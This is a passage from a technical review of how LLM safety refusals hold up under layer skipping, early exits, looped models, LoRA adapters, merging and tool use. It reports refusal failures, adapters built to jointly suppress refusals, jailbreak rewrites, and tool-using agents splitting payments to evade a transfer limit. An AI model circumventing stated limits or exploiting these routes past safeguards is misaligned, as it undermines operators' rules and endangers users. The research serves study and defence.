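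Li and Harris then restored one layer at a time. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 while the model processed the prompt lowered the unsafe-response rate from 50% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 lowered it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 didn't change it. Restoring layer 18 only while the model generated its answer also had no effect. Each of these tests adds the same amount of computation, so the number of layers that run doesn't reliably predict safety. Li and Harris report that restoring some layers made the model less safe. The sample was probably small, since the starting rate differs from the earlier 41.67% and the figures are consistent with as few as 32 prompts. With 32 prompts, restoring either of the best layers would have prevented nine unsafe answers.

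FlexiDepth never skips the first 16 layers, and by that depth the model already represents whether a prompt is harmful. Li and Harris trained a simple classifier on the state of the last prompt token at layer 16. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 still registered as harmful at layer 20 but got a harmful answer.

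In rare cases, skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. For example, the model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when layer 21 ran during the prompt, but wrote it when the token skipped that layer. Among cases where two judges agreed, six refusals became harmful answers and 170 did not change.

Other work supports a split between recognising harm and refusing. *HARC* (2026) computed a direction for each in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model that Li and Harris used. The two directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in layers 20 to 28, which FlexiDepth can skip. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared 18 base models with their chat versions. Attention already carried signals of harmfulness in the base models, while feed-forward networks mostly produced the refusals in the chat models. If so, DiffSkip would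 preserve recognition but lose part of the refusal, because it keeps all of the attention and drops feed-forward networks. DiffSkip's results fit this explanation, although the paper didn't test DiffSkip.

The location of refusal is less settled than this suggests. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied feed-forward weights from aligned models into their unaligned counterparts. Of the single blocks, layers 8 to 11 had the strongest effect, and neither FlexiDepth nor DiffSkip can skip them. Both results could be true, because later layers may have to pass on what layers 8 to 11 produce. But the experiment covered only two pairs of models, and copying weights into a base model is a different test from skipping layers in a chat model.

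### Training the router to keep refusals

SafeDepth also leaves Llama's weights frozen, but its router can skip any of the 32 layers, and its choices depend on whether the model is reading or writing. Li and Harris first trained each adapter to imitate the output of its full layer, then ran two training phases.

In Phase I, the router and adapters learned from Tulu-v2 to predict text well, to match the full model's predictions and to run fewer layers. Phase II trained only the router. Whenever the model gave an unsafe answer to a training request, Li and Harris switched one layer on or off for all the prompt's tokens and generated the answer again. If the new answer was safe, they repeated the test one token at a time within that layer to find out which tokens mattered. Where no single change was enough, they tried small combinations. The main loss for one request is

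$$-\log \frac{\sum_{G \in \mathcal{P}} e^{S(G)}}{\sum_{G \in \mathcal{C}} e^{S(G)}}$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of changes they tried, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of those that worked, and $S(G)$ is the router's score for change *G*. If they tried four changes with equal scores and one worked, the fraction is a quarter and the loss is 1.39. Training lowers it by raising the score of the change that worked. A second term preserves routes that already gave safe and useful answers.

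Phase II reduced the WildJailbreak rate from 46.8% to 30.21%, although again no whole number of prompts out of 96 rounds to the first figure. Refusals of XSTest questions fell from 15.2% to 4%, and the GSM8K score fell by about one point. Before Phase II, the adapters had learned to imitate full layers, and Phase I had trained them and the router to match the full model's predictions on general text. The WildJailbreak rate was still 46.8% after that training, so this kind of imitation isn't enough to preserve refusals.

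SafeDepth is still much less safe than the model it started from. On WildJailbreak it gave 29 unsafe answers, one fewer than DiffSkip and 21 more than full-depth Llama. Its advantage over the other skipping models is clearer on the other two jailbreak sets, where its rates of unsafe answers are roughly half of FlexiDepth's. Phase II used requests from WildJailbreak's training set, so the larger gains elsewhere suggest that the router learned something general about disguised requests. SafeDepth also lost some knowledge, scoring 59% on MMLU against 67% for full-depth Llama.

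Phase II only reroutes the model's computation and doesn't repair any layer or adapter. Liang and colleagues tried to prevent this shortcut in MoE models. A new kind of jailbreak might therefore lead the router back to an unsafe pattern, and the remaining 21% to 30% of unsafe answers on the jailbreak sets may include responses to requests for which no safe pattern exists.

The savings are smaller than the number of skipped layers suggests. SafeDepth did 30% less computation than full-depth Llama on GSM8K but 35% more on WildJailbreak, because harmful answers are longer than refusals. The version of FlexiDepth in *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* took 1.9% longer per token than the same model running all its layers. For now, operators have little reason to accept the loss of safety.

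### Answering from an earlier layer

For an early exit, Elhoushi and colleagues normalise the representation $h_\ell$ from an intermediate layer $\ell$ and multiply it by the output matrix *W*, just as they would for the last layer. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and they turn the scores into probabilities:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Exiting early works badly in an ordinary model, because the output matrix *W* has only received the last layer's results. When Llama 2 7B exited at layer 20 of 32, it completed a prompt mostly by repeating the word "bridge". To fix this, Elhoushi and colleagues drop layers at random during training, later ones more often, and train on the predictions of intermediate layers as well as the last. This raised the model's score on open-ended factual questions from 0.06% to 4% when it exited at layer 16,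 still far below the 23% it reached with all its layers. Without this training, a model that exits early is more likely to write gibberish than to help with a crime. A model that has learned to write well from an intermediate layer is a greater concern if nobody has tested its refusals there.

An earlier experiment, in *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), avoided the gibberish by taking only the first token of each answer from an intermediate layer and letting the model write the rest as usual. The model was Llama 2 13B chat, which has 40 layers. The researchers had a language model rewrite harmful requests to sound less obviously harmful and tested 100 of them. Without an early exit, Llama answered, or showed willingness to answer, 39% of the time. The single exit that raised this rate most, at layer 25, brought it to 40%.

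Ghandeharioun and colleagues emphasise that 55% of requests were answered by at least one exit after layer 13. They conclude that safety training builds safeguards into particular layers, with different layers stopping different requests. This is plausible, but the 55% is not directly comparable with the 39%, because it allows many attempts per request instead of one. A fixed early exit made almost no difference to safety in this test, though an attacker who could choose the exit for each request would gain more. The measure was also generous, because about a tenth of the rewritten requests were no longer harmful and a willing opening was enough to count as an answer.

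### Early exits in an image encoder

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors, and a language model reads those vectors together with the user's text. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder has 24 layers, and the language model normally receives the output of the second-to-last one. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, gave the language model the output of other encoder layers instead. They paired harmful written requests with harmless pictures, and the language model still processed the text with all of its layers.

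Bachu and colleagues' remedy, layer-wise PPO, slightly modifies PPO, a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback that limits the size of each update. They trained the language model on image vectors from an intermediate layer of the encoder instead of the usual ones, and kept the encoder frozen. The table shows the percentage of requests that LLaVA-1.5 answered harmfully before and after this training, averaged over groups of exit layers.

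| Exit layer | 100 custom prompts | Held-out requests from the training collection | AdvBench requests with everyday photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75 → 45 | 54 → 18 | 83 → 68 |
| 9–16 | 70 → 48 | 49 → 10 | 54 → 38 |
| 17–24 | 49 → 21 | 49 → 4 | 51 → 22 |

Exits from the first eight layers were clearly worse than late exits in two of the three sets. In the held-out set, the difference was only five points. LLaVA-1.5 answered about half of the requests even at late exits, which include those closest to the layer it normally uses, so it was not very safe to begin with.

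The training helped everywhere, most of all on requests similar to those it had used, but exits from the first eight layers remained the least safe in two of the three sets. Average accuracy on questions about pictures fell only slightly, from 48.7% to 48.2%. Accuracy was only about 25% for exits from the first eight layers, compared with 74% for late exits, so few developers would want to use the early ones anyway.

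Bachu and colleagues also argue from theory that the method should reduce harm. They adapt a known guarantee for PPO that sufficiently small updates don't lower the expected reward. The guarantee applies to the layer whose vectors the training used, so it doesn't cover exits that training left out.

Unlike layer skipping, this experiment ran the whole language model. The model refused less because it received image vectors unlike those in its training, even though they came from a harmless picture. A coverage log of which language-model weights ran would therefore have been identical for the safe and unsafe answers.

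### When leaving early helps

Exiting early can also protect a model from bad input. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that contain misleading material, such as worked examples with wrong labels. On these prompts, a model's accuracy often peaks at an intermediate layer and then declines, as later layers fit the answer to the bad examples.

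In their system, the model exits at the first layer whose confidence reaches a threshold, but never in the first half of the layers, which are often confidently wrong. If no layer reaches the threshold, the system discards the extra material and answers the bare question. To choose the threshold, they measure

$$\ell_c = \text{loss with the context and early exit} - \text{loss on the bare question}$$

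Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0. A context then scores 1 if it turns a right answer wrong, and −1 if it turns a wrong answer right. The method uses a set of test examples to find a threshold that keeps the average score below a chosen limit, such as 0.05.

This worked on eight classification tasks with four Llama models, and on reading-comprehension questions with a T5 model. In the reading test, the system fell back to using the question alone for 3% of the misleading passages and 0.9% of the helpful ones. For those misleading passages, using the question alone gave the better result 71% of the time.

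The conflict with Li and Harris comes mostly from different meanings of "harm". Wynn and colleagues call a context harmful if it makes the answer wrong, and none of their tasks requires the model to refuse. Both results could arise because later layers adapt the answer to the prompt. Skipping those layers reduces the influence of false examples, but it can also remove the step that turns a recognised danger into a refusal. It is still unclear whether early exit would weaken a jailbreak's influence more than it weakens the refusal, and FlexiDepth's results are not encouraging. Wynn and colleagues also note that their guarantee holds on average and doesn't cover particular worst-case prompts.

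### Drafting early and checking with the full model

Elhoushi and colleagues mainly use early exits for self-speculative decoding, which carries much less risk because the full model checks every drafted token. The model drafts several tokens from an early layer, then runs the remaining layers on the whole draft at once. It keeps the draft up to the first token that the full model would not have chosen, replaces that token with the full model's choice, and continues from there. Checking tokens together is faster than generating them one by one, and the method made generation 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast.

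If the model always picks the most probable token, as in their tests, the final text is what the full model would have written by itself. The method also works when the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Suppose the early layer gives a token probability *q* and the full model gives it *p*. The system accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens the draft had underrated, in proportion to *p* − *q*. The total probability of each token is then

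$$\min(p, q) + \max(0,\, p - q) = p$$

For example, suppose the early layer would begin an answer with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time, while the full model would begin with "Sure" 10% of the time and "Sorry" 90% of the time. The system drafts "Sure" in 80% of cases and accepts one in eight of those drafts, so 10% of answers begin with "Sure". It replaces the other 70% with "Sorry", which, added to the 20% already drafted as "Sorry", makes 90%. The output therefore has the full model's probabilities, however unsafe the early layer is.

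This guarantee holds only if the check is exact. If the system accepts drafts that are only close to the full model's choice, some of the early layer's behaviour gets through. The guarantee also refers to the full model after exit training, which can itself change behaviour. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score at full depth, for instance, fell from 66.5% to 60.5%. Developers should therefore test the safety of the full model after exit training. If the check is exact, the result will also apply to the faster system.

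### Looped models

A looped language model passes each token through the same stack of layers several times. Running fewer loops saves computation, as an early exit does, but still uses every weight at least once. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a family of such models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, trained with four loops. Its developers tested safety with one to eight loops on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. The models became safer as the number of loops increased, and the developers report that this continued beyond the four loops used in training. At four loops, the reasoning versions gave harmful answers 0.9% and 0.3% of the time.

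*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports that running a model with two loops instead of four raised the rate at which it gave real help with harmful requests from 3.8% to 20.5%. For the larger reasoning version of Ouro, the rate rose from 3.5% to 34.4% with a single loop, while 96% of the answers were still fluent. Refusals disappeared well before any other ability the researchers measured. They attribute this to safety training being done at one depth and not carrying over to shallower ones.

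The models may be less safe with fewer loops because a refusal needs more processing than a fluent answer, and training at four loops didn't require them to produce refusals sooner. Unused weights can't be the reason, because a single loop uses all of them. The absence of a depth from training isn't enough to explain it either, since the models were safe at five to eight loops, which were also absent from training. If the processing explanation is right, safety training with fewer loops should move refusals earlier. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) pursues this kind of remedy by aligning safety across loop depths.

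## Do adapters added later inherit the model's safety?

Skipping a layer removes weights that were present during alignment training. An adapter leaves those weights in place and adds new ones. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), changes a layer's output from $Wx$ to

$$(W + BA)\,x = Wx + BAx$$

where $x$ is the layer's input and training changes only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$. *B* starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, give the size of a typical adapter for Llama-3-8B as 84 million weights. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 16 gigabytes and the adapter less than 0.2, so an operator can keep one copy of the model in memory and load a different adapter for each customer or task.

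Most developers train adapters on a model that is already aligned, so alignment training never used the combined weights. Switching the adapter off restores the original model, but freezing the original weights *W* doesn't preserve the model's behaviour while the adapter is on. Arditi and colleagues' rank-one edit, which removes refusals, has the form $W + BA$, so even a very small adapter could do the same. It is less clear whether training on a harmless task pushes the weights toward such an edit.

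### Harmless training data

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its refusals. Later measurements on newer models are more mixed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for four models and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard, an automatic judge, rated harmful, using the most accurate adapter for each task.

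| Adapter's task | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science (ARC) | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in five, but most changes are small, and a change of about one point is within sampling error. The two largest increases are mostly an artefact. After training on ARC, where every answer is a single letter, the Qwen models often answered harmful requests with a single letter too, and Llama Guard rated many of these answers unsafe. The largest increase in a Llama model also followed training on one-word answers, so it may have the same cause.

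Safety usually got worse in the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues could not explain why. A developer who stops training early to save money might therefore release the least safe version. Whether training appears to reduce safety can also depend on the test. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

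Other studies disagree about whether this kind of training weakens safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially reduced the safety of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, though training on harmful data reduced it more. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports one test in which harmless training raised a model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%, but it also concludes that training on purely harmless examples can compromise an aligned model. Differences in training settings, test requests and judges could account for much of the disagreement.

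Results for medical models are worse on the whole. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from and found that both medical models had lower safety scores (4.50, down from 5.60, and 4.85, down from 6.40). *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning made one family of models safer and three less safe. These are finished models whose developers may have changed all the weights, so they are only indirect evidence about adapters.

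### Training against a refusal

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, suggest why training an adapter on harmless data sometimes makes a model less safe. If the model wrongly refuses some of the training requests, the adapter has to learn to answer them, and this may lead the model to answer harmful requests too. Training puts little pressure on the adapter to change refusals when the model already answers the requests.

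The test used Llama-3.1-8B and a judge that scores answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). Training an adapter on 100 ordinary harmless examples barely changed the average score for harmful requests, which went from 1.01 to 1.00. Four more training sets paired the same harmless answers with requests that the model was increasingly inclined to refuse.

| Training requests refused before training, % | Harm score after training |
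|---|---|
| 6 | 1.07 |
| 18 | 1.62 |
| 49 | 1.72 |
| 88 | 2.03 |

Each row comes from one training run, and the researchers deliberately rewrote the requests, so requests that a model refuses naturally might have a weaker effect. The concern is still realistic. A hospital or security company may want an adapter precisely because the model keeps refusing its legitimate questions. Filtering the data for harmful content wouldn't help, since Llama Guard flagged none of the 1,000 examples in a larger, similar training set. A developer could instead run the training requests through the aligned model first and count how many it refuses.

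### Adapters made by someone else

Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, according to *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026). Operators who download one also depend on its description being accurate. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), Aharon, Glazer and Aharon randomly sampled 80 public adapters, 40 for each of two model families. They checked whether each adapter was made for the base model they had specified and whether it changed the weights by more than a negligible amount. Only six met both conditions. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% were made for a different base model, often another version of the specified one.

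Those adapters may work well on the right model, but an operator could load one onto the wrong model without noticing and run a combination that nobody has trained or tested. The audit didn't measure refusals, so the effect on safety is unknown. In research on combining adapters, including faulty ones raised the measured interference between adapters by about ten percentage points.

### Combining adapters

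Operators can also use several adapters at once, by adding their changes together:

$$W' = W + \sum_i \alpha_i B_i A_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ sets the strength of adapter *i*. If an operator averages four adapters, each has a strength of a quarter. This lower strength matters most when the base model is unaligned and one adapter supplies all the safety. Zhang and You's team trained four adapters on such a model, one each for language understanding, mathematics, code and safety. With the safety adapter alone, the model refused about 93% of harmful requests. With all four merged, it refused 86.6%, even though the team's method, LoRI, keeps adapters in nearly unrelated directions to reduce interference. They report that ordinary LoRA adapters interfere more.

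*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) defines a measure for this kind of loss, called retention:

$$\mathrm{Ret}_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{U_i(\text{merged}) - U_i(\text{base})}{U_i(\text{adapter } i) - U_i(\text{base})}$$

$U_i$ is the score on adapter *i*'s own task, which for a safety adapter could be the refusal rate. If the base model refuses 20% of harmful requests, the safety adapter raises this to 90%, and merging with adapter *j* lowers it to 55%, retention is (55 − 20)/(90 − 20), or a half. The paper also reports the lowest retention across tasks, because the average can be high even when refusals drop. Retention is less useful when the base model is already aligned. A mathematics adapter hardly changes the refusal rate, so the denominator is close to zero, and it is better to compare the refusal rates directly.

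Merging doesn't always harm refusals. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), Choudhary, Rocha and colleagues merged two fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-1B, one trained to refuse jailbreaks and the other to classify how harmful a request is. With each of four merging methods, the merged model still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks but lost most of its ability to classify. The two sets of weight changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions, but the refusal changes were four to five times larger in each layer. If size decides which skill survives, a small safety adapter could lose its effect when merged with a large task adapter. Merging can also add safety. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) made medical and financial versions of Llama 3 substantially safer by blending in the weight changes from alignment training.

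Researchers deliberately built the clearest examples of safe parts forming an unsafe whole. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes adapters that seem harmless one at a time but suppress refusals when loaded together. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes a similar attack using whole models, in which merging raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.9% to as much as 85.4%. These results show that testing each part separately is not enough to guard against an attacker. Neither paper measures how often ordinary adapters, each safe on an aligned model, become unsafe together by accident, and there is little evidence on that question.

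### Testing 20 adapters

Suppose a company has 20 adapters for one model and wants to test them on Vishnubhotla and colleagues' 1,840 harmful requests. If the system only ever uses one adapter at a time, 20 tests are enough. If it can combine them, the number grows quickly:

| Combinations tested | Number | Answers to judge | Time at 10 answers a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapters | 20 | 36,800 | 1 hour |
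| Pairs | 190 | 349,600 | 10 hours |
| Triples | 1,140 | 2.1 million | 2.4 days |
| All subsets, including none | 1,048,576 | 1.9 billion | 6 years |

This assumes that every adapter is either off or at full strength. Allowing half strength as well gives $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, combinations.

Testing every pair of adapters is feasible, but it may miss problems that only appear when more are combined. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) measured interference between adapters in a model's output and found 0.003 for two adapters, 0.198 for four and 0.821 for six. High interference alone did not ruin the model's performance, but merging six adapters at 1.5 times normal strength reduced its score on a coding task from about 0.9 to 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 in three runs. The paper measured task performance rather than refusals, but there is no obvious reason why refusals would be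 less vulnerable than coding.

A company could avoid much of the testing if each adapter barely changed the model's behaviour outside its own domain. *Palette* (2026) trains such adapters for operators who want to relax refusals in particular domains for authorised users. Each adapter is trained to reproduce the unmodified model's activations outside its domain, so operators can add adapters together without training a new one for every combination.

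The adapters' contributions add, so measuring each one separately puts a limit on their combined size. Suppose that, for a harmful request outside every adapter's domain, each contribution $B_iA_ix$ is at most 1% as large as $Wx$. Any subset of the 20 adapters then contributes at most 20% as much as $Wx$, so 20 measurements cover about a million combinations. However, this limit is for one layer with a given input, and small changes in one layer alter the input to the next. It also applies only to requests like the ones measured, and a jailbreak may be quite unlike them.

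### Steering adapters away from refusals

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, repairs an adapter after training. It takes the weights of an aligned model, subtracts those of its unaligned version, and treats the difference as a guide to the directions that matter for safety. From this it computes a matrix *C* that projects an adapter's change, $\Delta W = BA$, onto those directions. As *SafeMERGE* (2025) also explains, a test in each layer decides whether to use the projection:

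$$\Delta W' = \begin{cases} C\,\Delta W & \text{if } \cos(\Delta W,\, C\,\Delta W) < \tau \\ \Delta W & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a layer with only two weights, where alignment training increased just the first, an adapter that changes the weights by (3, 4) has a projection of (3, 0) onto the alignment direction. The cosine similarity between the change and its projection is 0.6. This is below a threshold *τ* of 0.85, so Safe LoRA replaces the change with (3, 0). It keeps a change of (4, 1), which has a similarity of 0.97. It also keeps (−4, 1), which has the same similarity but pushes the first weight back towards its value before alignment. The test checks whether an adapter moves along the same line as alignment training, regardless of which way it moves, so Safe LoRA relies on adapters seldom moving backwards.

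In practice, Safe LoRA usually reduces harmful answers, but it can also reduce accuracy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied it to the same four models and tasks, again picking the most accurate version each time. The rate of harmful answers was lower than with ordinary LoRA in 11 of 16 cases and higher in five, though one of those increases was only 0.03 points. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K, the rate fell from 6.9% to 3.2% and accuracy barely changed. The safest version reached 2.5%, but its accuracy dropped from 68% to 50%. On the science questions, the most accurate Safe LoRA version of the same model was less accurate than ordinary LoRA (70% against 74%) and gave more harmful answers (6.7% against 3.6%).

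SaLoRA (2025) is designed to preserve the model's activations on safety prompts during training. Since the adapter adds $BAx$ to the layer's output, this means keeping $BAx$ small whenever $x$ comes from a harmful request. In the test by Li and colleagues where harmless training raised refusals to 95%, SaLoRA raised them to 99%. It was much less effective against harmful data. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, attacks succeeded 84% to 88% of the time with SaLoRA, compared with 94% to 96% with ordinary LoRA.

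Later methods change how the repair works. *SafeMERGE* tests layers much as Safe LoRA does, but repairs those that fail by merging them with layers from a safety-trained model. It reports better trade-offs than other defences on four models. *CSULoRA* (2026) splits each adapter into components by how much they overlap with the alignment directions, then shrinks them by the smallest amount its rule allows. It greatly reduced successful attacks after harmful training, but its only safety test was AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests.

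All of these methods need a good aligned model to work from. When Hashemzadeh and colleagues tried Safe LoRA with Mistral-7B, they took the aligned weights from another developer's model because Mistral's own instruction-tuned version gave poor results. If the adapter runs on an unaligned base model, there may be no safe behaviour to preserve. *CSULoRA* also acknowledges doubts about whether safety occupies separate linear directions. *You Snooze, You Lose* found that the correction an unsafe adapter needs differs between domains, and it trains a non-linear network to supply that correction. The network must be retrained for every base model.

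### Safe answers from unsafe adapters

Hashemzadeh and colleagues' SafeMoE combines 18 harmful adapters with trained routers, making safety depend on the route by design. Used one at a time, the adapters gave safe answers 2.8% of the time on average, less often than the unaligned Mistral-7B underneath them. The complete system gave safe answers 91% of the time, compared with 9.5% for a single larger adapter trained on the harmful and safe answers together. The safe answers used to train the routers came from four categories of harm, but the system also answered safely 81% to 97% of the time in the other categories.

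The researchers also tried two simpler forms of routing, each with one adapter per token. In the first, the router chose an adapter for each token and used it in every layer, and 84% of answers were safe. In the second, it chose one adapter at the end of the prompt and kept it for the whole answer. This system became unsafe, as one would expect from a single harmful adapter. The 84% is more surprising because no token passed through a mixture of adapters, so the safety must have come from switching adapters between tokens. Hashemzadeh and colleagues think the early tokens matter most because they set the direction for the rest.

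In one control with a trained router and four untrained, random adapters, 80.5% of answers counted as safe, but they scored only 1.1 out of 10 for how informative they were. An uninformative answer can easily count as safe, so this doesn't show that a router can produce good behaviour from any set of adapters. SafeMoE's safe answers scored about 8, so they didn't count as safe merely because they were uninformative.

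Choosing two adapters from 18 gives each layer 153 possible pairs, so the 32 layers of Mistral-7B allow about 8 × 10⁶⁹ combinations for each token. Hashemzadeh and colleagues report how often the router uses each adapter, but not how often it uses each pair. In the version with one adapter per token, the least used adapter ran on 2.3% of tokens, while an even split would give each adapter 5.6%. If two adapters each had a 2.3% chance of selection and the choices were independent, they would run together on roughly one token in a thousand.

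There is reason to expect SafeMoE to have trouble with the rare combinations, because its base model is unaligned and every adapter is harmful, so nothing else compensates if the router chooses badly. In an ordinary aligned model, a token on an unfamiliar route still passes through attention layers that have learned to favour refusal. Hashemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to the weights could bypass the router, so they restrict the release.

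Attacks through the prompt give a rough idea of how often the router itself fails. The researchers had another language model repeatedly rewrite harmful requests to find versions that worked. This succeeded for 1% of requests from HarmBench but 25% of requests from the collection that had supplied the training categories. They didn't record which adapters ran in the successful cases, so it's unclear whether rare combinations were responsible. One could test this by forcing each of the 153 pairs into a single layer while the system answers 100 harmful requests, which would take 15,300 answers per layer. Comparing the results with how often the router picks each pair would show whether the rare ones are less safe.

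## Does safety learned in conversation hold when the model uses tools?

Giving a model a tool changes none of its weights. Suppose a bank gives a model a tool for transferring money. Before the conversation starts, the bank's software adds a description of the tool to the model's input, usually in JSON, a standard notation for structured data:

```
{"name": "transfer",
 "description": "Send money to an account.",
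 "parameters": {"account": {"type": "string"},
                "amount": {"type": "number"}}}
```

When a customer asks for a payment, the model can write a request such as `transfer("B", 1000)`. The software makes the payment and adds the result to the conversation as text. The model reads the result and writes either an answer or another request. This loop can run many times. In *Ostinato*, Guo (2026) recorded coding sessions of 42 to 100 turns.

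In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested a model under rules that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a payment to get around the limit. Without tools, the model refused a request to transfer $2,000, citing the limit. When it had a working transfer tool, it responded to the same request by sending $1,000 twice.

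As in other cases of tool use, the same weights can produce both the refusal and the transfers, so the gap may come from which situations safety training covered. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, training might also have missed some of the experts that process tool calls.

### Do tool calls use different experts?

There is indirect evidence that tool calls use different experts from chat answers. Koo, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Expert Pruning for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied systems where one mixture-of-experts (MoE) model plays several roles, such as planner and reviewer. They sorted its output into nine kinds, including planning, computing and testing, and found that different kinds used different experts on every task they measured. When they gave the model identical text under different roles, expert use did not diverge, so a role affects routing by changing what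 the model writes. Tool calls look quite unlike chat answers, so they may be routed differently too. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also reports that some experts in late layers enforce formatting rules, which tool calls depend on.

Evidence from compressed models is less clear. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes removing 30% of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model scored 28% on one programming test when the experts to keep were chosen using general web text, and 71% when they were chosen using a broader mixture. On another programming test, web text gave the better result, 52% against 15%.

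Guo measured how many experts DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses to read a short tool result or user message. A single turn of 128 to 511 tokens used 51% to 74% of all the routed experts. This is a large share, but less than the model would use if it spread tokens evenly across experts. It picks six of about 256 experts per layer for each token, so 128 evenly spread tokens would reach about 95% of them.

None of these studies compares the experts a model uses when it refuses a request in chat with those it uses when it responds to the same request with a tool call. Logging both would be simple. But expert routing can't be the general explanation for unsafe tool calls, because dense models, which have no separate experts, make them too.

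### The same request in chat and with tools

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues found that a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks when people had rewritten the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat (described in Cartagena and Teixeira, *Mind the GAP*, 2026). AgentHarm, another early benchmark, scored refusals and completed harm but did not report how often both occurred in one run. Refusal rates differed widely between web agents in *SafeArena* (2025), where Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of direct harmful requests and Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused any.

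In the bank experiment, Llama 3.1 70B never gave rule-breaking advice in chat. With the tool, it made or attempted a forbidden transfer in response to 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B made no forbidden transfers for plain requests, but its rate for internal adjustments was 76%. When a request described an emergency, Mistral sometimes made the opposite mistake, suggesting a way round the limit in text without making the transfer.

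The real difference is probably smaller than the one measured in the experiment. A chatbot with no transfer tool can't transfer $2,000 whatever the limit is, so its refusal is only weak evidence that it would follow the rule if it had one.

For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law that a chatbot could also answer harmfully in text. Each request had a chat version and a version for a model with tools. Fixed rules checked every tool call for violations, such as asking for protected health data or leaving out a required approval. The last column below is calculated from the paper's totals.

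| Model | Refused in chat, % | Unsafe call if it refused in chat, % | Unsafe call if it did not refuse in chat, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 29 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 23 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63 | 13 | 24 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 14 |

Each of the five models, all dense, made unsafe tool calls for some of the requests it had refused in chat, but less often than for the requests it had not refused. Refusals seem to carry over in part, although the requests a model refuses in chat may simply be the more obviously harmful ones.

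A model can also have a low rate of unsafe calls because it seldom uses tools. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It called a tool for 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. *AgentBoundary* (2026) covers 2,787 families of related tasks and reports that no system consistently both completed authorised work and blocked hidden harm.

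Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the wording along with the tools. The tool versions name specific tools and the chat versions don't mention any, so the wording may explain some of the difference. Adding safety reminders to a neutral system prompt also had a large effect, reducing the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

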